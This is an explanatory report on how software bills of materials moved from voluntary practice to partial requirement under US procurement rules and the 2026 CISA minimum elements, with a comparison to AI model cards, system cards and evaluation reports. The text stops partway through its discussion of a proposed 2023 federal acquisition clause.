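# How Software Bills of Materials Went from Voluntary Practice to Requirement, and What This Means for AI Safety Documentation

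## Software bills of materials and AI safety documents

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal, nested list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. Software companies first wrote SBOMs voluntarily, but governments now require them for some purchases and under some laws. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers also began voluntarily publishing documents about the models they release, chiefly model cards, system cards and evaluation reports. How much the history of SBOMs applies to these documents depends on how similar they are to SBOMs.

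### What an SBOM lists

A component is a unit of software, such as a library, that developers build into a larger product. Few programmers write a whole product themselves. For common tasks, such as reading dates or compressing files, they use ready-made code from other companies or from open-source projects, which let anyone reuse their code. Those components usually contain further components, which is why the definition that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners use includes the word "nested". CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". *Software Security in Supply Chains*, a guidance page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also makes the comparison with food. It takes its definition from Executive Order 14028,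 the cybersecurity order that President Biden issued in May 2021.

The bill of materials is much older than software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces it to engineering drawings from the First World War that listed a weapon's parts and their quantities. Carmakers kept structured parts lists in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the 1960s IBM wrote software to track the millions of parts in NASA's Apollo spacecraft. Software adds a difficulty that carmakers do not have, because anyone can copy an open-source component without placing an order, and its developers often don't know which products contain it.

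A fictional example shows what the list is for. A hospital buys WardPlan, a program for staff rotas. The producer, Alder Software, built it on three components, and one of those, printform, contains a fourth, packfold, which compresses files. A simplified SBOM for WardPlan would look like this:

| Name | Version | Producer | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| WardPlan | 4.2 | Alder Software | (the product itself) |
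| calview | 3.1 | Calview Project | WardPlan |
| datalink | 2.0 | Northgate Data | WardPlan |
| printform | 5.4 | Printform Ltd | WardPlan |
| packfold | 1.8 | Packfold Project | printform |

A researcher announces that packfold version 1.8 and earlier lets an attacker take over the machine it runs on. Version 1.9 fixes the flaw. The hospital keeps the SBOMs for all its software in one database, so a technician can search for the affected versions and find WardPlan within minutes. The last column shows that WardPlan contains printform, which contains packfold. The technician therefore knows that Printform Ltd must release a version with the repaired packfold, and Alder must then release a WardPlan with the new printform. This may take weeks, and the hospital can take WardPlan off the internet until then.

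Without the list, the hospital knows that packfold is faulty but not which of its several hundred products contain it, so it has to write to every supplier. Alder's engineers chose three components for WardPlan, and packfold is not one of them, so they may reply in good faith that WardPlan does not use it. They will learn that printform contains packfold only if somebody takes printform apart or its producer answers the same question. Attackers don't need the list, because they can try the flaw on every machine they can reach.

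CISA holds that if an SBOM does not list the component with a new flaw, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. This works only if the SBOM lists every component, including those inside other components. Had Alder listed only its three direct components, the hospital would have wrongly concluded that it was unaffected, which is arguably worse than having no list. A match can also mislead, because WardPlan might contain packfold but never run the faulty part of it. NTIA's *Software Bill of Materials*, an index of documents from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, includes a companion format for this case, the Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A supplier uses it to state whether a particular flaw affects a product.

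### Two real cases

In December 2021, a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Java programmers had put Log4j into thousands of other packages. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), there was no "customer list" for Log4j and no list of the products that contained it. Organisations "scrambled to discover where they used" it. One US cabinet department reported 33,000 hours of work on its own networks, though that figure covers the whole response, not just the search. During the emergency, CISA compiled a public catalogue of affected products with help from outside researchers.

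Much of the trouble came from how deep the flaw lay in the dependency chain. SecurityWeek reported a Google analysis that found it more than one level down in over 80% of the affected packages. In most it was five levels down, and in some nine. The producer at each level has to release a fix before the producer at the next level can.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best to the Log4j flaw already knew where they used the software, and it recommended better SBOM tools. It pointed to secure coding and expert review, not SBOMs, as what might have prevented the flaw, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j in 2013 lacked the resources for either. An SBOM helps organisations find affected software faster, but only after somebody has discovered the flaw by other means.

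An SBOM also goes out of date. On March 31, 2026, two versions of Axios, a component that JavaScript programs use to send web requests, brought in a malicious component named plain-crypto-js. It downloaded software that gives an outsider remote control of a machine, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026). The Axios versions immediately before these two were safe to return to, so an SBOM from a product's previous release would have shown a harmless Axios. This is a good reason for CISA's rule that every new version of a product should have a new SBOM. Removing the malicious component would not have been enough for anyone who had already installed it, so CISA also told them to replace passwords and keys that the intruders might have taken.

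### SPDX, CycloneDX and machine-readable lists

Nobody can do this by eye for hundreds of products with hundreds of components each. An SBOM therefore has to be machine-readable, meaning that a program can pick out every item without a person interpreting the text. A person can understand a sentence in a manual such as "WardPlan uses several open-source libraries, among them a recent packfold", but a search program could not reliably identify which word is the name, and the sentence gives no version number. In a machine-readable file, the name, version and parent component each have their own field, always with the same label.

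SPDX and CycloneDX are the two most widely used formats for software bills of materials. A community of developers released SPDX in August 2011, when companies needed to track the licences on the code they reused. The OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, released CycloneDX in March 2018 to trace security flaws that a product inherits from its components. According to Zhang and colleagues, licensing gave companies a reason to keep component lists years before governments asked for them. Both formats have since become international standards, and both use text notations such as XML, so a person can open a file and read it.

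The format specifies how to write an entry. A US government baseline called the minimum elements, published in 2021 and revised in 2026, sets out what a list must contain to count as an SBOM. Even a perfect SBOM does little for a buyer who cannot use it. NIST warns federal agencies that their security will probably not improve if they cannot take in, analyse and act on the data.

### Model cards, system cards and evaluation reports

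A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a trained AI model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed the idea and was presented at a conference in January 2019. It argued that buyers had no way to know where a model would fail. Commercial face-analysis systems, for example, had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this came to light only after the systems were in use.

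"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are conditions under which performance may vary, such as a person's age, the type of camera or the lighting. The paper's central demand is that developers break results down by these factors instead of giving one average. The intended readers range from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by its decisions.

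One of the two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card recommends it for light uses, such as finding happy pictures in an album, and rules out using it to judge emotion. It also gives error rates by age and gender, which show that the program's "smiling" labels were wrong most often for older men. The other card compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such terms more evenly, so a model card, like an SBOM, is valid for only one version.

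Later writers have kept the model card's outline but given risks more prominence. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of rules for open AI releases, lists risks and mitigations alongside intended uses and evaluation, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had put them under ethical considerations.

A system card is a longer report on a released AI system, meaning the model and the filters, instructions and tools around it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write their own and publish them when they launch a major model. Regulators, researchers, journalists and business customers read them. A typical card describes safety tests, such as whether the system will help with a cyberattack or how easily users can get around its restrictions by rewording their requests. It then describes the remaining risks and the safeguards against them.

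An evaluation report is narrower. It describes particular tests run on a model, including the method, conditions and results. The developer may write it, or an outsider such as a government institute or an independent testing group. Its readers are mostly specialists: staff deciding whether to release the model, officials, and other testers who want to repeat the work. They need to know which version the testers used, which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how the testers scored the answers. System cards often summarise several such evaluations.

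### Composition and behaviour

An SBOM lists a product's components, much as a food packet lists ingredients, while the AI documents mostly describe how a system behaves. Mitchell and colleagues modelled part of their intended-use section on the warning labels on food and toys. They also pointed to electronics datasheets, which record how a part performed under stated test conditions.

Anyone who has the software can, in principle, check whether its component list is accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe one tool that compares a Java program's SBOM with the compiled program, and another that recomputes the digital fingerprints of source files and matches them against the recorded ones. To check a claim about an AI model's behaviour, an outsider needs access to the model, the test material and the original settings, and the result still depends on choices that reasonable people make differently.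 For example, the error rates on the smile-detection card hold for one cut-off score, and changing the cut-off could reduce missed smiles but increase false detections.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the usefulness and accuracy of a model card "relies on the integrity of the ...". They thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon, and they wanted third-party audits as well. They had small, single-purpose models in mind, and a general-purpose chatbot has far more behaviour to describe.

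A missing entry also means different things in the two kinds of document. If a complete SBOM doesn't list packfold, the product doesn't contain it, but a system card may omit a dangerous ability either because testers looked and found nothing or because nobody looked. The hospital's search worked because the announcement of the flaw and the SBOM used the same name and version number. Behaviour has no such shared identifier, so discovering that one model gives dangerous advice does not show which other models would do the same.

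SBOMs and AI safety documents partly overlap. Model cards have a section on training data, which is part of a model's composition, although Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might be unable to provide more than basic information. A product built on another company's model contains that model much as WardPlan contains printform, so AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) extend the SBOM to models and datasets.

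The law can still require descriptions of behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender, and clinical trials test how a drug behaves. However, the regulator could also refuse to approve the drug, and the effect of that power should not be credited to the reporting format.

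### Four degrees of obligation

When people call a document "required," they may mean any of four degrees of obligation. A bakery example can illustrate each one.

- **Voluntary.** The baker pins the recipe for a loaf to the shop wall because customers like to see it. She can take it down tomorrow.
- **Requested by a buyer.** A couple ordering a wedding cake ask for a full list of ingredients. The baker may refuse, and may lose the order.
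- **Required by a contract.** A school agrees to buy bread on condition that an ingredient list comes with every delivery. If the baker stops sending it, the school can withhold payment or end the contract. A bakery that does not supply the school has no such duty.
- **Required by law.** Packaged bread in a supermarket must carry an ingredient list, whoever buys it, and an official can penalise a producer who leaves it off.

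SBOMs exist at each of these levels. CISA notes that the 2026 minimum elements create no new requirements, and the document advises organisations to request SBOMs from their suppliers. NIST goes a little further, advising that federal agencies "should require" suppliers to provide access to SBOMs, but this binds a supplier only once it is in a contract. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a law that requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

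Even specialists blur these levels. Zhang and colleagues write that Executive Order 14028 "mandates" SBOMs for software sold to US federal agencies, but the purchasing rules that followed the order let each agency decide whether to require one. A company could therefore need an SBOM to sell to one agency but not to another.

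## How a voluntary process agreed on a minimum content

Companies had reason to keep component lists because open-source licences usually set conditions on reuse, and a company that loses track of its components can break those conditions without noticing. Most licences require a credit to the author, and some require a company to publish the source code of any product that includes the component. *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (NTIA, 2021) describes licence management as an early use of SBOMs. Software identification (SWID) tags, an international standard since 2009, also began with licences, as SPDX did. The tags label the programs installed on a machine, and according to meeting notes from NTIA (2019), they were originally meant to track how many copies a customer was entitled to install.

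In its 2018 notice *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency*, NTIA traced the phrase "software bill of materials" to academic work from 1995 and found that many organisations already tracked components internally, for security or licensing. Producers had less reason to share a list meant for finding security flaws, because it is most useful to the customer, whereas a licence list protects the producer.

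### The 2014 bill

Congress considered forcing them to. In 2014 a serious flaw called Heartbleed came to light in OpenSSL, an open-source component that secured much of the web. On December 4 of that year two Republican members of the House of Representatives, Ed Royce and Lynn Jenkins, introduced H.R. 5793, the Cyber Supply Chain Management and Transparency Act. Rosenzweig (2014), in *Cyber Supply Chain Security*, listed what it would have required of anyone selling software, or products containing it, to the federal government. Contractors would have had to:

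- supply a bill of materials of all third-party and open-source components, with version numbers;
- show that those versions had no known vulnerabilities for which a less vulnerable alternative existed, unless they had a written exception;
- provide a secure way to update the product when new flaws appeared;
- deliver the fixes within a reasonable, specified time.

The bill would have let contractors supply the list in confidence, according to the official summary on ProPublica's *H.R.5793* page. It went to the House oversight committee on the day Royce introduced it, got no further, and expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

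The timing alone could explain this, but the bill also had opponents. Trey Hodgkins of the IT Alliance for Public Sector, a trade group, called it "kind of draconian" in Government Technology's *Will Open Source Security Be on the Federal Agenda in 2015?* (2015). He said it repeated precautions companies already took, and that his group had told the sponsors so. He did not elaborate when asked what the industry had proposed instead.

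The list was probably the easiest of the four duties to meet. Showing that components have no known vulnerabilities is much harder, because researchers keep finding new ones and many do no harm in a particular product. NTIA later cited vendors' data suggesting that only a relatively small percentage of vulnerable components affect security where the software runs. Under H.R. 5793, a contractor might have had to replace a component, or apply for an exception, because of a flaw that no attacker could reach.

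### A process with no power to bind

In 2018 NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, tried a different approach by inviting anyone interested to a series of meetings on "software component transparency". Its notice cited no statute that would let the agency impose the result. The notice relied instead on three public consultations since 2015, in which many participants had asked for community-led solutions. NTIA promised to act only as convener and wrote that solutions "need not be prescriptive or regulatory". The meetings would not produce a technical standard, and NTIA would judge their success by how widely organisations put the findings into practice.

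Allan Friedman, NTIA's director of cybersecurity initiatives, ran the process. He had spent over a decade as a technology policy scholar at institutions including Harvard and Brookings, according to his CISA biography (2023). The first meeting took place in Washington and online on July 19, 2018. The speakers included producers, such as Oracle and Siemens Healthineers, and a buyer, the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian.

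Participants divided the work among four groups, whose charters NTIA published. "Understanding the Problem", later renamed "Framing", worked out what an SBOM should contain. "Use Cases and State of Practice" interviewed organisations about how they already used SBOMs. "Standards and Formats" compared the existing file formats, and "Healthcare Proof of Concept" arranged for device manufacturers and hospitals to exchange real SBOMs. Each group had two or three volunteer chairs and met weekly or every two weeks. All participants met every three or four months to discuss the drafts.

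NTIA asked for consensus but set no voting rule. Its rough notes from a June 2019 meeting suggest that the groups often reached agreement by leaving out what they could not settle. The Framing group had agreed on five baseline elements: the component's name, supplier, version and hash, and the author of the SBOM. (A hash is a digital fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.) Members were still debating whether each element should be compulsory. They had left out licence information, the original reason for many component lists, because it was not needed to find vulnerabilities. The formats group declined to name a "winner" between SPDX and SWID. One participant said that developers and security staff were very interested in CycloneDX, but that the group had overlooked it. The group replied that it had discussed the format. NTIA later accepted CycloneDX alongside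 the other two.

At the same meeting, a participant speaking for the US Department of Defense said that a hundred SBOMs would not help it monitor or repair anything, and suggested making suppliers responsible for writing the list, watching for new flaws and fixing them. Friedman called the idea worth exploring but said the groups were "starting with the transparency layer". H.R. 5793 had combined similar duties. By setting monitoring and repair aside, Friedman kept the talks on the part that producers were most likely to accept.

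### The hospital trial

The best evidence from the process came from a small trial, which participants described in NTIA's *Software Component Transparency* (2019). The device manufacturers Abbott, Philips and Siemens Healthineers took part, as did the hospital operators Cedars-Sinai, Christiana Care, the Mayo Clinic and NewYork-Presbyterian. A project manager from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, led the writing of the report.

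The hospitals first listed the devices they owned, and the manufacturers chose one or two for the trial. In April 2019 the manufacturers began writing SBOMs for these devices in SPDX, SWID or both, and placed the files on a shared online drive. NTIA slides indicate that they did so under a non-disclosure agreement. In May the hospitals loaded the files into their security monitoring systems or processed them with their own scripts. They compared the components with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, and all of them quickly found components with known flaws. A hospital could use this information before installing a device to decide whether to keep it on a separate part of the network.

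Much of the rest did not work. No manufacturer supplied dependency information. Without it, WardPlan's SBOM would have no "Part of" column, and the hospital could still find packfold if it was listed but would not know that it had to wait for Printform Ltd to release a fix. The manufacturers had no authoritative source for component names, so two of them could name the same component differently. Hospital staff had to match many names to the vulnerability database by hand. Hospitals' equipment inventory databases could not import the files. Some manufacturers had no system that could produce the component list automatically, so they gathered the data by hand.

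All the hospitals also noticed that nobody had a way to check whether an SBOM was accurate and complete. They accepted the lists "as is".

The trial therefore showed that producers could write SBOMs and hospitals could use them, at least for a few devices that the producers had picked, but not that either could do so for thousands of products. A second phase tested the VEX format, in which suppliers state whether a flaw affects a product, and used two systems of component identifiers side by side. According to NTIA, this phase did not achieve its goals of including hashes, using CycloneDX, or having manufacturers take in SBOMs from their own suppliers. Manufacturers need their suppliers' SBOMs to produce a nested list, because they often cannot see inside the components they buy.

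### The 2021 minimum elements

Participants handled such gaps with the motto "crawl, then walk, then run", which NTIA (2022) recalled when it closed the process. They first asked for what most producers could already supply and planned to add the rest as tools improved. In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM. NTIA issued a draft, *Software Bill of Materials Elements and Considerations* (2021), on June 2. The agency allowed 15 days for comments, received about 88, and interviewed 32 federal officials. It could work this quickly because volunteers had spent almost three years writing the material behind the draft.

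The final text appeared on July 12, 2021, and has three parts: data fields, automation support, and practices and processes. The seven data fields are shown here with entries for the fictional component packfold.

| Field (2021) | What it records | Entry for packfold |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who created the component | Packfold Project |
| Component name | The supplier's name for it | packfold |
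| Version | Which release it is | 1.8 |
| Other unique identifiers | Codes for looking it up in databases | pkg:generic/packfold@1.8 |
| Dependency relationship | What contains it | Included in printform 5.4 |
| Author of SBOM data | Who wrote this entry | Alder Software |
| Timestamp | When the author assembled the data | March 3, 2026, 09:15 |

The June draft included a hash instead of a timestamp. In the final text, NTIA moved the hash to a list of recommended extras. It explained that a tool examining a finished program may not have the exact original file, and that different methods of computing a hash give different values.

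Automation support means that programs must be able to produce and read the list. NTIA accepted SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags and excluded proprietary formats. Some commenters wanted a single format, but NTIA noted that many experts doubted whether the government should choose one. It also noted that computers are good at converting one format into another.

The practices and processes cover how organisations make and exchange SBOMs. There are six:

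- **Frequency:** the supplier issues a new SBOM with every new build or release, and a corrected one when it learns more about the components.
- **Depth:** the list should include components at every level, but must include at least the top level, in enough detail for a reader to trace the rest.
- **Known unknowns:** the author marks where its knowledge of the dependencies stops. Readers should assume that a list is incomplete unless the author states otherwise.
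- **Distribution and delivery:** the SBOM reaches those who need it in good time, either with the software or through a link to the exact version.
- **Access control:** a supplier may keep the SBOM confidential, but must set out the terms and allow customers to load the data into their security tools.
- **Accommodation of mistakes:** customers tolerate occasional honest errors, though not deliberate concealment or "willful ignorance".

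The rule on depth made the standard much easier to meet. Alder could have met the 2021 minimum by listing only calview, datalink and printform, and marking the contents of printform as unknown. The hospital would not have found packfold in that list, but it would have known to ask what printform contained.

### The 2026 revision

Nextgov's *The Government's Software Transparency Journey Moves from Plan to Practice* (2021) reported Friedman's move to CISA that year. He coordinated the SBOM work from there. SecurityWeek's *SBOM Pioneer Allan Friedman Joins NetRise to Advance Supply Chain Visibility* (2025) notes that people often called him the "Father of SBOMs". He left CISA in August 2025, the month it published a draft revision of the minimum elements. CISA issued the final version on July 29, 2026, with 17 partners, including the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from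 Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

The revision keeps the seven original fields, with some changes of name and definition, and adds ten.

| New field (2026) | What it records |
|---|---|
| SBOM author signature | A digital signature that shows who signed the SBOM and whether anyone has changed it since |
| SBOM data format name | The format, such as SPDX or CycloneDX |
| SBOM data format version | Which version of that format |
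| SBOM generation context | Whether the author made the list before, during or after the building of the software |
| SBOM tool name | The program that produced the list |
| SBOM tool version | Which version of that program |
| SBOM version | Which edition of the list this is |
| Component hash value | The component's digital fingerprint |
| Component hash algorithm | The method used to compute the fingerprint |
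| Component license | The terms on which others may use the component |

Most of the new fields describe the SBOM itself and help a recipient judge how much to rely on it. For example, an SBOM made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program, because the build may bring in a different version of a component. Licences, which the Framing group had left out in 2019, became part of the minimum.

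CISA also said that an SBOM should now include all the software's components, however deeply nested. It explained that the old minimum of top-level components had reflected the limits of the tools in 2021. CISA dropped SWID tags because few people used them for SBOMs. It also replaced the rule on tolerating mistakes. Under the new rule, SBOM authors should correct errors promptly, and customers may consider errors when they assess a supplier's risk.

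The 2021 rule on "known unknowns" had confused people, partly because it did not distinguish information the author lacked from information the author withheld. Under the new rule, an author who leaves out required information should state which is the case. For example, Alder would state whether it does not know which version of packfold is in printform or is keeping the version confidential. If it is keeping the version confidential, it should also have a process for customers to ask about redacted security information. Customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential component data.

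This rule works only for gaps that the author knows about. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the revision has no test for missing components, since CISA left checking "accuracy, coverage, and completeness" out of the minimum elements. If Alder's tool overlooks packfold, Alder will sign a list without it, the signature will be valid, and the hashes of all the listed components will match. CISA suggests that customers can look for unlisted components with tools that analyse the finished program, but it does not require this. The hospitals had raised the same problem in 2019. Without a required check, CISA's claim that recipients can now "expect SBOM data to be accurate" is hard to accept, particularly as different tools can produce different lists for the same program.

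### Agreement and its limits

H.R. 5793 would have required contractors to supply a bill of materials before producers and buyers had agreed on what one should contain. They reached that agreement through the NTIA process, which also produced a working example from hospitals. When the White House wanted a definition within two months, NTIA had one almost ready. Congress could have ordered someone to write a definition, but Siemens and its customers probably would not have already tried it out together.

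However, producers risked little by agreeing, because nothing in the text bound them. Their trade associations objected once SBOMs looked likely to become mandatory. In November 2022 the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, wrote to the White House budget office to criticise a plan to require federal agencies to collect SBOMs. According to DFRLab's *Why Do SBOM Haters Hate?* (2023), an article from the Atlantic Council think tank, the lobbying group argued that SBOMs were not "scalable" and varied in quality and completeness. The article called this strange, since companies that these associations represent, such as Google and Microsoft, had publicly praised SBOMs. It argued that wider use was perhaps the quickest way to improve quality. One of its authors worked for Chainguard, a software supply-chain security company, and so had a commercial interest in SBOM adoption,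 but the article also conceded that much about how people would produce and use SBOMs was still unsettled.

Cloud software is one example, because its producer may change it so often that a new SBOM for every version would overwhelm both the producer and its customers. In 2021 NTIA recommended that cloud providers simply state that they keep an SBOM internally. CISA now applies the minimum elements to cloud software too, but has not specified how often providers should deliver the SBOM.

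Component naming has proved harder still. A vulnerability database might list a component as "packfold" while an SBOM lists it as "Packfold compression library", and a program comparing the two may not match them. Names also change when companies merge or when developers copy an open-source project and develop it separately. NTIA thought a single worldwide naming system was unlikely and preferred to let each supplier manage its own names. Under the 2026 revision, each component should have at least one identifier, preferably from a widely used system. The revision also replaces "supplier" with "producer", because people had disagreed about whether a distributor counted as the supplier. CISA acknowledges there is still no universal solution, so a search can miss a faulty component even when the SBOM correctly includes it.

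## How US purchasing rules took up the SBOM, 2021 to 2026

The US government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a law for the whole market. Between 2021 and 2026, it tried to do this for software security. The president instructed the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OMB instructed the agencies, and the agencies were to pass the conditions on to the companies they bought software from. SBOMs were part of the plan from the beginning, but OMB never required agencies to obtain them.

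### SolarWinds and the 2021 order

In December 2020, security researchers discovered a back door in Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing computer networks. Intruders had hidden it in official updates, so customers installed it themselves. The software reseller Carahsoft reports in *Technology by Policy* (2024) that 18,000 customers were infected, including nine federal agencies.

An SBOM would probably not have exposed the back door. The intruders had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added their code to the company's own program, so customers had no outside component with a known flaw to look up.

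The law firm Akin Gump, in *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain* (2021), described Executive Order 14028 as a direct response to incidents such as SolarWinds, but also to years of growing concern about suppliers. SBOMs belong to that longer history, as NTIA's volunteers had been working on them since 2018. Without SolarWinds, though, the White House might not have issued the order that included them.

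President Biden signed the executive order *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) on May 12. Section 4, on the software supply chain, instructs officials rather than companies. It tells NIST to issue guidance with "standards, procedures, or criteria" on ten subjects. The first is secure development, including separate build systems, stronger login checks and encryption. The seventh is "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product", directly or on a public website. The secure development measures relate much more closely than SBOMs to what went wrong at SolarWinds. The ninth subject is attestation, a producer's signed statement that it follows certain practices, given instead of the underlying evidence.

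The order then set out how the guidance would reach companies. OMB had to take "appropriate steps to require that agencies comply" with the guidance when they bought software. The Department of Homeland Security had a year to recommend contract language requiring suppliers to meet the requirements and attest that they did. The council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal contracts, would receive the recommendation and amend the FAR "as appropriate". Agencies would have to remove noncompliant products from their existing contracts only after a final rule.

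Many people nevertheless describe the order as an SBOM mandate. About two weeks after Biden signed it, Tech Newsday reported in *Biden Signs EO To Improve Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) that the order "requires that products provide" an SBOM. The software vendor Anchore titled a blog post *Latest Cybersecurity Executive Order Requires an SBOM*. The mistake is understandable because NIST's guidance had to cover SBOMs and OMB had to make agencies follow it. If OMB had turned every item in the guidance into a requirement, agencies would have needed an SBOM for each product they bought.

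OMB did not do so. In August 2025, while the order and OMB's memoranda were still in force, CISA stated in a Federal Register notice, *Request for Comment on 2025 Minimum Elements* (2025), that "binding government-wide policies currently do not require that agencies obtain SBOMs" from their vendors, and that no statute or regulation did either. Anchore also writes that the order has since been rescinded, but according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, it has not.

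### Attestations required, SBOMs optional

OMB's main instruction to agencies was memorandum M-22-18 of September 14, 2022, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, told agencies that they "must only use software provided by software producers who can attest" to following NIST's practices. For SBOMs she chose much weaker words. An SBOM "may be required by the agency in solicitation requirements", depending on how critical the software is or on the agency's own judgement. (A solicitation is the document in which an agency invites companies to bid.)

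Suppose the hospital using WardPlan belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department would need a statement from Alder Software before using a new major version of WardPlan. In it, Alder would give its name, list the products covered, and confirm that it followed the practices on a standard form. OMB preferred a single statement covering a whole company or product line, and Alder could reuse that statement for every agency.

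If Alder could not vouch for one of the practices, it had to name that practice, explain how it was limiting the risk, and write a plan with milestones. The department could keep using WardPlan if it found these documents satisfactory. It could also require an assessment by an outside firm if the software was critical.

M-22-18 covered less software than the order had. Biden had told OMB to cover all software procured after the date of the order, and to require either compliance or a plan for older software. The memorandum applied only to software developed after September 14, 2022, and to older software that received a major new version after that date.

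The first attestations, for critical software, were due on June 11, 2023, but the standard form was not ready. Wiley Rein's *OMB Extends Timeline for Collection of Software Attestation Forms* recounts that CISA had issued a draft that spring. On June 9, Young issued a second memorandum, M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023), which gave agencies three months from OMB's approval of the form to collect attestations for critical software and six months for the rest. OMB and CISA released the form in March 2024, so the deadlines fell in about June and September of that year, more than three years after the order.

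Under M-23-16, only the producer of the finished product had to attest. Alder would attest for everything in WardPlan, and Printform Ltd and the Packfold Project would not have to sign anything. Agencies also needed no attestation for software that anyone can get free of charge, such as web browsers, because its users cannot negotiate with the producer. The memorandum was stricter about producers that fell short of the required practices. An agency had to stop using the software if it was not satisfied with the producer's plan, and even if it was satisfied, it had to ask OMB for an extension.

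Young reasoned that the producer of the end product is best placed to make it secure, so the producer should bear the burden, not the agencies. SBOMs rest on a different idea, that customers should be able to see for themselves what a product contains. M-23-16 does not mention SBOMs, but the practices it lists include keeping records of where a product's internal and third-party code came from. Alder would therefore have much of the information needed for an SBOM, but the hospital would see only a signature.

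### How an instruction to agencies reaches a company

Neither memorandum bound Alder directly. The Department of Veterans Affairs would have to put the requirement into a request for proposals, and Alder could decline to bid. If Alder bid and won, the requirement would become a term of its contract. Alder would then sign the attestation and, if the department had asked for one, deliver an SBOM.

If the attestation was false, the department could end the contract, and the government could sue under the False Claims Act. The act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs without asking the engineers risks liability. An employee who knows the statement is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.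 Since 2022, the government has increasingly used the act against contractors with weak cybersecurity, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

This liability gives companies a good reason to check their practices before they sign. It also gives them a reason to resist any promise they cannot easily verify, and a complete list of nested components is one of the hardest to verify.

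### Section 6722 and the industry's objections

In July 2022, while OMB was preparing M-22-18, the House of Representatives passed its version of the annual defence bill, which contained a stricter rule. Section 6722 would have required companies bidding for certain Department of Homeland Security contracts to submit a bill of materials, certify that each item on it was free of known vulnerabilities affecting the product's security, and report any vulnerabilities they did find, with a plan for dealing with them. Much of this resembled H.R. 5793 from 2014, although that bill had covered the whole federal government.

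Trade associations asked Congress to remove the section, and the final defence act of December 2022 did not include it. Their lobbying may not have been the only reason, because negotiators drop many provisions when they reconcile the House and Senate versions. The Information Technology Industry Council's letter to OMB in November 2022 was part of the same campaign. In 2022 and 2023, the associations argued that SBOM tools were immature, that agencies could not use the data, and that component lists might expose confidential information.

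The associations had a point about the tools. CISA's 2025 notice acknowledges that in 2021 few tools existed for creating and managing SBOMs, and that most producers and customers were unfamiliar with them. The Atlantic Council's reply to the associations had expressed the hope that wider use would raise quality. CISA found that by 2025 tools could also share, analyse and manage SBOMs. This happened without a general federal mandate, which suggests that the associations were right that tools could mature before a mandate. However, producers were by then also preparing for medical-device and European rules, so the improvement was not purely voluntary.

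The Atlantic Council reply is weaker on the agencies' capacity, because more SBOMs do not help an agency that cannot read them. The deadlines in M-22-18 show how little was in place. Agencies had 180 days to assess their training needs and plan how to teach staff to review attestations and other evidence. OMB and CISA were also to build a central repository for these documents, but CISA had until about March 2025 just to evaluate what the full system would need. Still, an agency with the right tools and staff could use an SBOM straight away, so limited capacity is a better argument for letting agencies choose whether to ask for SBOMs, as M-22-18 did, than for banning them from asking.

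The worry about secrets is reasonable, since a component list can show competitors which suppliers a company relies on. But M-22-18 had the agency keep the SBOM unless the producer published it, and the minimum elements allowed SBOMs to be kept confidential. A repository holding the SBOMs of thousands of companies would be a more serious risk, because one break-in could expose them all.

### The proposed acquisition rule

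The government came closest to a general SBOM requirement on October 3, 2023, when the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA published *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) in the Federal Register, proposing a new clause for federal contracts. The clause mainly covered cyberattack reporting, but it would also have required contractors to provide an SBOM "for each piece of computer software used in performance of the contract", whether or not an attack occurred. Contractors would have had to update the SBOM with each new build or major release.

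Contracting officers would have put the clause in all contracts, including those for small purchases and off-the-shelf products, and contractors would have passed it on to subcontractors that used or supplied information technology. Because the clause included the word "used", Alder would have owed an SBOM for WardPlan and, on a plain reading, for the help-desk program it used to answer the hospital's questions. Another company makes that program and might refuse to supply one.

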